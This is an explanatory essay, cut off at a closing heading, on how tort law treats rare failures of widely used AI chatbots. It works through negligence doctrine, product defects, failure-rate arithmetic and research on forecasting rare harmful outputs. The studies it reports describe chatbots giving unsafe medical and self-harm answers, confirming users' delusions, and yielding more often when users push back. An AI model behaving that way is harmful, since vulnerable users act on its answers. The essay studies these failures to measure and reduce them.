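# Legal foreseeability and acceptable failure rates for AI systems used by millions of people

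## What does tort law ask of a company whose product sometimes fails?

Tort law lets a person who has been wrongfully injured claim compensation from whoever is responsible. In the United States it is mostly state law, built up by judges case by case, and it covers car crashes, botched operations, exploding bottles and, in the last few years, conversations with AI chatbots. The chatbot cases are awkward largely because so many people use the products. A chatbot can answer safely in almost every conversation and still be certain to hurt people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that if a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

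Courts usually consider such a risk one injury at a time. In the Supreme Court of California's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a grocery company's truck driver had parked beside a freeway to eat a snack, and a motorist veered off the road, hit the trailer and died. The jury heard about that one crash and assigned 10 percent of the fault to the truck driver and 90 percent to the motorist, which reduced his widow's award from about $4.8 million to $475,298. Nobody had to decide how often a grocery company may let its drivers make such stops. For a chatbot, the important question is a similar one about how often it may fail, and existing legal categories address that only indirectly.

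### Why the same question can get a dangerous answer

A language model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For text, the output is a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one word at random, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature T, a word with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring word and a high one spreads it more evenly across the options.

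Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and a correct reply begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 99.99 percent and "Yes" 0.01 percent, about one reply in ten thousand will begin with "Yes", and the model will then generate the rest of the reply to fit that beginning. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it contains the unwanted behaviour. A service's failure rate is the share of its conversations in which the chatbot does what it should not, averaged over everything that users type.

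Angell and colleagues found that testing a model once per request can miss harmful answers that appear over many tries. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on the first measure, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

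Turning the randomness off does not solve the problem. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, each under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of prompts. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, 5 to 12 percent of prompts got different verdicts across seeds, partly because of rounding in the computer chips and partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. And if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, a dangerous answer will reach everyone who asks. Prompts about self-harm were the most stable category in the study, which is somewhat reassuring, but there were only fifteen of them, and twenty answers to each could easily miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand.

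Both experiments used models far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots, and both counted bad text rather than injuries, so their percentages should not be applied to a commercial service. The mechanism does apply there, and it means that a past safe answer is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for injury caused by a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The claimant must establish every element of negligence. Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, a set of law-school notes, list five: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damages. *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*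 (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2001) found that nearly every state counted four, but the usual four-part list covers the same ground by treating factual cause and scope of liability as one element.

Suppose a man with a bad cold asks a chatbot whether he can combine a painkiller with a cold remedy. Both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), which damages the liver in overdose. The chatbot's reply to this question nearly always includes a warning, but this time the reply is that the combination is fine. He takes full doses of both for several days and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

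**Duty.** The company would normally owe the man a duty of care if he was physically injured. California's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the Supreme Court of California allows exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. The duty doesn't depend on whether he paid for the chatbot. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the opening case in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. If the harm is only financial or emotional, as Ramakrishnan points out, negligence law recognises a duty only in narrow circumstances, and many people harmed by a chatbot in these ways would have no claim.

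**Breach.** The man must next show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The law judges the company's conduct, including how it trained and tested the system, what it knew about medicine questions, and which safeguards it left out, so the wrong answer is not itself the breach. Proving a breach can be expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a claimant reach the jury by showing only that the system flagrantly malfunctioned.

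The usual test for **factual cause** is "but for". Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes this as whether the injury would have happened if the defendant had done what a reasonable person would have done. So the man has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had taken the missing precaution, not if there had been no chatbot. If he would have taken both medicines whatever the reply, he loses. If the precaution would have made bad replies rarer without eliminating them, the question is much harder to answer.

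**Scope of liability.** A careless defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Lawyers long called this limit "proximate cause". The standard illustration is a father who gives his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because it might go off, so the father is not liable for the bruised foot. For the same reason, the company would not be liable if the man in our example had dropped his phone on his foot while reading the reply. It could be liable for liver damage, because that is the risk that makes bad advice about acetaminophen dangerous.

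**Damages.** The plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury. If the man had ignored the reply, he would have no claim, however reckless the company had been. Dangerous answers that nobody follows therefore never reach a court, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the failure rate.

### Foreseeability in three places

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and scope of liability, and Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, complains of its "accordion-like meaning". Much confusion about rare harms comes from mixing up these three uses.

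When deciding duty, the judge asks whether a whole category of conduct could foreseeably injure people. In *Cabral* it was enough that a vehicle parked beside a freeway may be hit by one that leaves the road, and the details of the accident did not matter. For the chatbot, the judge would ask whether wrong answers about medicines can injure people. They clearly can, and a low failure rate hardly changes that. Some states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its third Restatement of tort law, adopted in 2010, removes foreseeability from duty (Steenson, 2023). The drafters worried that judges were calling injuries unforeseeable to take cases away from juries. Iowa's supreme court had already adopted this approach in 2009, according to *The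 Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015). California still treats foreseeability as a major factor in duty.

The failure rate matters most in deciding whether the company breached its duty of care. The Restatement's main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions, which lawyers know in algebraic form as the Hand formula. A danger counts as foreseeable if a reasonable company would have foreseen it, even if this one did not. Zipursky also points to a Restatement comment that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. A developer that never measured how often its system fails on medicine questions could not safely defend itself by saying it did not know the rate.

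The third use of foreseeability concerns the type of harm. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the Supreme Court of California explained that the jury may consider foreseeability twice, once in deciding whether the defendant was negligent and again in deciding whether the negligence was a legal cause of the injury. The Restatement's preferred test is whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ in the gun case. It is foreseeable that a child given a loaded gun might drop it on someone's foot, but under the Restatement's test the person who gave the child the gun isn't liable for that injury, because the risk that made the act careless was that someone would be shot.

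None of this settles how to treat harm that is nearly certain across millions of users but very unlikely for any one of them.

### Product liability

A second route to compensation depends on whether the product was defective. In 1965 the American Law Institute endorsed a rule, section 402A of its second Restatement, that makes commercial sellers liable for injuries from dangerously defective products even if they took all possible care. Most states adopted it. In its 1998 Restatement, the Institute sorted defects into three types, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, sets out in full.

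A *manufacturing defect* exists when an item departs from its intended design, as when one truck in the line leaves the factory with a bad bolt. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case about a pickup whose rear axle came apart, the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had left out this element of deviation. It is unclear whether the medicine answer qualifies. Every user of a given chatbot version normally draws on the same model, so there is no faulty copy to point to, and Ramakrishnan thinks "manufacturing defect" is probably the wrong label even for egregious flaws. A claimant might reply that the Texas court referred to deviation from "specifications or planned output", and that nobody planned this output. The label matters because if each bad answer were a manufacturing defect, the developer would have to pay for the resulting injuries, and a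 low failure rate would be no defence.

A *design defect* is a flaw in the way the whole product line is designed. Courts have two main tests for it, and the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) explains when each applies. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Jurors apply their own everyday experience, and the manufacturer may not answer with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court kept this test for failures that ordinary users can judge. *Soule* itself turned on how a Camaro's wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision, about which ordinary drivers have no idea, and the jury should not have received that instruction. (The error was harmless, and the driver kept her $1.65 million.)

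For such cases, courts can use the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test. The jury weighs the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The 1998 Restatement bases its definition of a design defect on the same comparison and requires a "reasonable alternative design". For the chatbot, that could mean different training or a second system that checks answers about medicines. Refusing all medicine questions would be safer in one sense, but it would deprive many people of correct warnings.

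The tests are alternatives in California, according to the notes to the state's standard jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, so a product can fail one and pass the other. Rare failures count very differently under the two tests. Likelihood is an explicit factor under risk-utility, so a developer with a low failure rate would want the jury to hear about it. Under consumer expectations, one shocking answer might be enough for the product to fail. General Motors objected in *Soule* that this test invites jurors to isolate a single accident instead of considering how the whole product serves all its users. The court confined the test to suitable cases but refused to abolish it. The test might or might not suit a case about a chatbot. A juror can conclude without an engineer's help that a chatbot should not recommend an overdose, but how often it can be expected to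 make that mistake is a technical matter.

*Failure to warn*, the third type, covers foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced. A line under the chat window about possible mistakes is a general warning, but it may not be adequate for someone deciding what to swallow, particularly if the company knows of a specific weakness that the line does not mention.

### Product or service?

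All of this assumes that the chatbot is a product. Someone who supplies a service, such as an accountant or a doctor, is ordinarily liable only for negligence. If the chatbot is a service, the man with the damaged liver must prove that the company was careless. If it is a product, he can try to prove a defect instead, which may avoid an inquiry into what the developer's staff did or should have done.

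Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. Claimants have responded by pleading both theories, and courts have only begun to rule on how they apply to chatbots. The American Law Institute is drawing up principles for this area from existing tort doctrine in a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

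In practice, strict product liability for a chatbot's design differs less from negligence than its name suggests, because a risk-utility trial would involve much the same evidence as a negligence trial: how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and what it would have cost to prevent. Classifying the chatbot as a product matters most where a claimant can use the consumer-expectations test or call the failure a manufacturing defect. Product liability also depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover some AI harms, such as injuries from a model that a developer uses only internally.

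### What the company may have to pay or do

Compensatory damages pay the injured person for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter especially bad conduct, although current US law greatly limits them, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* lists injunctions alongside both kinds of damages as tort remedies. An injunction is a court order to do something, such as withdraw a feature, or to stop doing something. Regulatory penalties are not part of tort law. A public authority seeks or imposes them for breaking a statute or rule, and depending on the rule, it may be able to act before anyone is hurt.

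## How does a small failure rate become a number of injured people?

A jury deciding whether a company was careless has to consider how likely an injury was. The expected number of injuries from a chatbot is the product of four numbers: how many people use it, what share of them are in a situation where a bad answer could hurt them, how often the answer they get is unsafe, and how often an unsafe answer causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened.

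The figures in the table describe an invented chatbot with 100 million weekly users, who have 1 billion conversations with it each week. A few of those users are in crisis, for example because they are thinking about suicide.

| Step | Invented figure | Result each week |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the chatbot | 100 million | 100 million users |
| Users who have a crisis conversation (one each) | 0.1 percent | 100,000 crisis conversations |
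| Crisis conversations with an unsafe response | 1 percent | 1,000 unsafe responses |
| Unsafe responses that lead to a death that would not otherwise have occurred | 1 in 200 | 5 deaths |

Five deaths a week comes to 260 a year, or 5 per billion conversations. If the number of users doubles, so does the number of deaths, even though the chatbot is no worse. Halving any of the other three numbers halves the deaths.

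The 1,000 unsafe responses amount to 1 percent of crisis conversations, one per 100,000 weekly users, or one per million conversations, so a failure rate means little unless its denominator is stated. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.9999 percent of its conversations contain no such failure, even though the chatbot gives an unsafe response to one in every hundred people who turn to it in a crisis.

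The denominator of each rate has to be the cases left over from the step before, or the result will be wrong. An analyst who applied the one-in-a-million rate to the 100,000 crisis conversations would expect one unsafe response every ten weeks instead of 1,000 a week.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

Five deaths a week is a long-run average, and some weeks would have two deaths or nine. If the deaths are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of no deaths is e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

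If the expected number of deaths is 1, the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent. With 5 expected deaths a week, the chance is 99.3 percent, and a week without a death would occur about once in three years. Over a year, with 260 expected deaths, at least one is practically certain.

Suppose a small company runs the same model for 100,000 weekly users, with the same rates at every step. It should expect 0.26 deaths a year, which means about a 23 percent chance of at least one. A regular user of either service runs the same risk, about 2.6 in a million per year. The large company can be nearly sure of causing a death only because it has a thousand times as many users.

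### Repeated use and clustered failures

The risk also builds up for each person. If each conversation has an independent chance p of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Users of the invented chatbot average ten conversations a week, or roughly 500 a year. If p is 1 in 10,000, a person who has 500 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of at least one failure.

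Risk also builds up with repeated use in real data, though less than the formula predicts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. They used another AI model to score the safety of the answers. About one conversation in five contained an answer they classed as high-risk, but 51.6 to 61.7 percent of users, depending on the country, had received at least one. If every user had had the average of twelve health conversations, each with an independent one-in-five risk, the share would have been above 90 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that some people use chatbots much more than others, so the high-risk answers are concentrated among those who ask the most.

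Teenagers' use is also uneven. They average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, while fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average user's risk is a poor estimate of the risk in that small group, particularly if its members are also more troubled than most.

Each message may also be riskier in a long conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported that its three newest models responded appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3 percent of single messages from users clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm. In test conversations with several turns, two of those models responded appropriately in only 86 and 78 percent of scenarios. The two tests used different material and different standards, so length alone may not explain the drop. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock,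 Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, because it varied the teenager's replies within the same scenario, in 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80 percent of the chatbots. When a user argues with the chatbot, the chance that its next response fails therefore depends on the earlier messages.

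The third source of clustering is the model itself, because all of a chatbot's users may get a new one in the same week, whereas thousands of doctors make their mistakes separately. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI began replacing the default ChatGPT model for everyday chats, for both free and paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports how the new models did in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 percent for the previous model to 90.1 percent for one of the replacements, so failures tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. If an update did triple the invented chatbot's unsafe responses, expected deaths would rise from 5 to 15 a week and stay there until someone noticed.

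Clustering makes weeks without failures more likely, but it does not change the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the individual chances whether or not failures occur together. A chatbot that caused no deaths in nine weeks out of ten and 50 in the tenth would average 5 a week. The chance of at least one death in a given week would be 10 percent, compared with 99.3 percent if deaths occurred independently at the same average rate, so its developer could learn very little from nine weeks without a death.

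### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025

The best-known real figures for the second number in the chain, the share of users in a risky situation, come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had just updated its default model, GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It published estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress, and measured how much the model's responses had improved since the August version. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

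| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Reduction in responses that fell short | Score on hard test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 65% | 77% → 91% |
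| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% |

ChatGPT did not necessarily harm the people in the third column. Many would have been in distress anyway, and most may have received a good response. The three groups also can't be added together, because one person can show more than one sign. SigmaLive's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT mental health data amid scrutiny* reports that OpenAI still acknowledged to the BBC that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people.

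The estimates are also fragile because what they measure is so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15 percent, are planning suicide. A detector that catches 90 percent of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the estimate becomes 0.235 percent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares its task to screening for a rare disease. It also warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

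People have often misread the test scores by applying them to all conversations. The model gave the desired response in 91 percent of the suicide and self-harm cases, but those cases came from a set of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw out bad responses. The 9 percent failure rate therefore can't be multiplied by 1.2 million people to conclude that ChatGPT failed 108,000 of them. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* came close to this inference when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 percent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is why the August model scored only 27 percent on mental health, and the score doesn't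 mean that ChatGPT was mishandling 73 percent of all such conversations that summer.

The figure of 108,000 is not a count of failures for two further reasons. The test counted a response as falling short if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, whether it was clumsy or dangerous. The test also scored responses, while the 1.2 million are people, each of whom may have sent many messages that week. The number of dangerous responses is probably far smaller than 108,000, but it can't be calculated from the disclosure.

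Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. But they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and on hard cases like these, experts disagree about a response more often than the new model fails the test.

The most important omission is the rate of bad responses before and after the reductions, which OpenAI must have estimated to calculate the percentages. A 65 percent cut could take that rate from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. For the invented chatbot, whose unsafe rate in crisis conversations is 1 percent, it would reduce expected deaths from 5 a week to 1.75. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes a general warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI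 until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The announcement fits that description, although the 1.2 million figure did not reflect well on OpenAI.

### Rates measured in real conversations

Developers have since published more about production traffic, meaning conversations with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the October figures, described early measurements from trials in which some users received the new models. The company said that undesired responses in sensitive situations were extremely rare, which left wide error bars in trials of this size, and it gave no rate.

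OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives absolute numbers. The company had the new model write the last reply in a sample of past conversations, then graded the replies with software. This forecasting method has its own sources of error. OpenAI predicted that about 0.02 percent of replies would break its mental health policy, down from 0.03 percent for the previous model. For harassment, the forecast was 8.6 replies per 100,000.

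The missing third number, the chance of an unsafe response to someone in a crisis, cannot be calculated from the 0.02 percent and the October 2025 figures. In October, 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and dividing 0.02 by 0.01 gives an impossible failure rate of 200 percent. The two figures must measure different things. The policy may cover much more than emergencies, and the grading software may be raising false alarms (OpenAI says its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour). The figures are also eight months apart. So even OpenAI, which has disclosed the most, has not published a usable rate of unsafe responses among people in crisis.

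Anthropic has not published one either, but its researchers ran the largest study of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about being watched. They point out that at 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

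Unlike most studies, this one also looked for effects on users. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a distortion of reality had taken hold, such as the user acting on a false belief. In about another 0.018 percent, the user had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who is harmed may never return to the chat to mention it. But a regretted message is far from an injury that would be compensable under tort law.

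The averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion, as did about 5 percent of those about health. The rate was under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A developer could therefore lower its overall failure rate by attracting more programmers. Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so their ratings are a poor way to find failures.

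Much of the difference between Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's rate of one in five and the rates below one in a thousand comes from how they are defined. The one-in-five rate applies only to health conversations, which were about 8 percent of the total, so high-risk answers appeared in roughly 1.7 percent of all conversations. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less on a seven-point scale, where 3 means only "somewhat unsafe". The median score was 6. An AI model, not a doctor, scored the answers, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as a measure of risk, not of harm that occurred.

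Two of the study's results should still worry a developer. When the judge also saw what users had revealed about themselves in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, because advice that is harmless for most people, such as advice to fast, can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A test that scores answers in isolation misses these failures. The high-risk share also rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although the version after GPT-5.1 did better in India and Nigeria. Scores in OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, improved. People may have started asking newer models harder questions, which the study cannot rule out.

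One group of outside researchers has attempted most of this calculation. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations with US users in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to the users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 12 million conversations about suicide or self-harm over the year. They then applied failure rates from OpenAI's tests, which fell from 60 percent to 8 percent by the end of the year, and got about 4 million failures.

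That total is almost certainly much too high, because it treats scores on deliberately hard cases as typical of ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues are more interested in the trend, which can be accurate even if the totals are consistently too high. They estimate that such conversations tripled between 2024 and 2025 while failures rose by a factor of 1.7, so total harm probably grew even though the average conversation became safer. The same could plausibly happen with any product whose user base grows faster than its failure rate falls, so a developer can report steady progress on safety in a year when more people are hurt.

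### The number nobody has measured

Researchers have estimates, of varying quality, for the first three numbers in the chain. They have none for the fourth, the chance that an unsafe response causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened. The invented example uses 1 in 200, but the chance could be 1 in 20, which would mean 50 deaths a week, or 1 in 20,000, which would mean fewer than 3 a year. This unknown therefore matters more than all the disputes about test scores.

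Counting deaths among users would not be enough to find how often unsafe responses cause deaths. Suppose that 8 of the 1,000 people who received an unsafe response later died by suicide, and that 3 of them would have died even if the response had been safe. The chatbot caused the other 5 deaths, or 1 for every 200 people. But nobody can directly observe how many would have died anyway. The most reliable way to estimate that number would be to give unsafe responses to a random half of people in crisis, which no ethics board would allow. Researchers could instead compare similar users before and after a model update, but they would need to link private chats to medical or death records, and even then the people who received unsafe responses might differ from the rest.

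The available evidence is mostly lawsuits, news reports and interviews, as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) observes. The paper cites two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, and cautions that such accounts do not establish causation. The accounts also suggest that the chain from an unsafe response to an injury may be too simple. If harm builds up over months, no single response is the unsafe one, and the right unit to measure might be a user's whole history with the chatbot.

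Incident databases do not provide the share of failures that injure someone. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues found only one individual case of chatbot-related suicide in the OECD's database for the United States in 2024, and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025. Dividing these counts by their estimate of millions of failures would produce a tiny and meaningless rate, because the databases record only what reaches the news and the estimate of failures is inflated.

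Safeguards outside the chat also complicate the fourth number, because they may prevent an injury even after a bad response. OpenAI alerts some parents whose teenagers discuss self-harm, but nobody outside the company knows how often the system fails to send these alerts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 reports that testers tried more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts, despite explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The test was too small to establish a failure rate, but it shows that one should not assume the alerts work.

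The calculation so far also leaves out the people a chatbot helps. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, notes in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that AI can broaden access to mental health support. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm avoided from the harm caused. In the invented example, 99,000 people in crisis receive a safe response each week. If one in 20,000 of those responses prevented a death, the chatbot would prevent about 5 deaths a week, as many as it causes. Nobody has measured this rate either, and it depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, since someone who would have called a crisis line gains less than someone who would have talked to nobody.

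The 1 in 200 comes from comparing the chatbot with a safer one, as the but-for test does, rather than with no chatbot. A chatbot could therefore prevent more deaths than it causes and still cause 260 deaths a year that better responses would have prevented. Subtracting the lives saved helps to decide whether the service should exist. Deciding whether the company should have added a particular safeguard requires knowing how many of the 260 deaths that safeguard would have prevented and how many helpful responses it would have blocked.

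## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be predicted?

A developer needs a very large number of test conversations to estimate the rate of a rare failure before release by counting failures. If each conversation independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A developer that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

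The hypothetical chatbot causes 5 deaths per billion conversations. To show a lower rate, the developer would need about 600 million conversations without a death, or roughly four days of traffic from its 100 million users. The test would have to use real people, because simulated users can't die, and about three people could be expected to die during the test.

Testing for unsafe responses takes far fewer conversations. They occur once per million conversations, so 3 million conversations would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the developer tested only crisis conversations, where 1 percent of responses are unsafe, 300 would be enough. Measuring the failure rate takes more conversations than detecting a single failure. One failure in 3 million conversations is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 120 million and 1 in 540,000. To get within 20 percent of the true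 rate, the developer would need to see about 100 failures, which would take about 100 million ordinary conversations or 10,000 crisis conversations.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A safe answer looks the same whether the chance of a dangerous one was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. They measured each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a dangerous answer, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

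A few questions often account for most of the risk. Suppose that 999 questions each have a one in a million chance of causing a failure, and one question has a one in ten chance. If a user asks each question once, the expected number of failures is about 0.101, and the one risky question accounts for 99 percent of it. As more people use a chatbot, somebody will eventually ask a question riskier than any in the test. The developer therefore needs to predict the failure probability of the riskiest question users will ask.

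Extreme value theory deals with this kind of problem. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. For a wide range of distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

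log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n questions, the highest score should be near the level that only one question in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)). In effect, every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^(−4), so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast for 10,000 questions is then 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 questions it is about 1 in 60. A developer that had asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

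To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 questions seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

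These results are good for such a hard problem, but imprecise. The average miss in the wider set was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by at least that much. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers, whereas real harmful answers can be worded in many ways.

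A service can fail often because thousands of questions each carry a small risk, so the highest probability for any single question is not the figure that matters most for expected injuries. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all n questions, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that this combined risk could be high even when no single question was especially risky. Their forecasts from 1,000 test questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

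The largest gap is that the test and "deployment" questions came from the same source. If real users ask a rare kind of question that the test lacks, a forecast based on the ten highest test scores will miss it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses the problem by changing the model. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model so that results on the first better predicted results on the second. They report much better forecasts with little or no loss of safety. The method still can't help with kinds of questions that are also missing from the training inputs.

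### Making rare answers common

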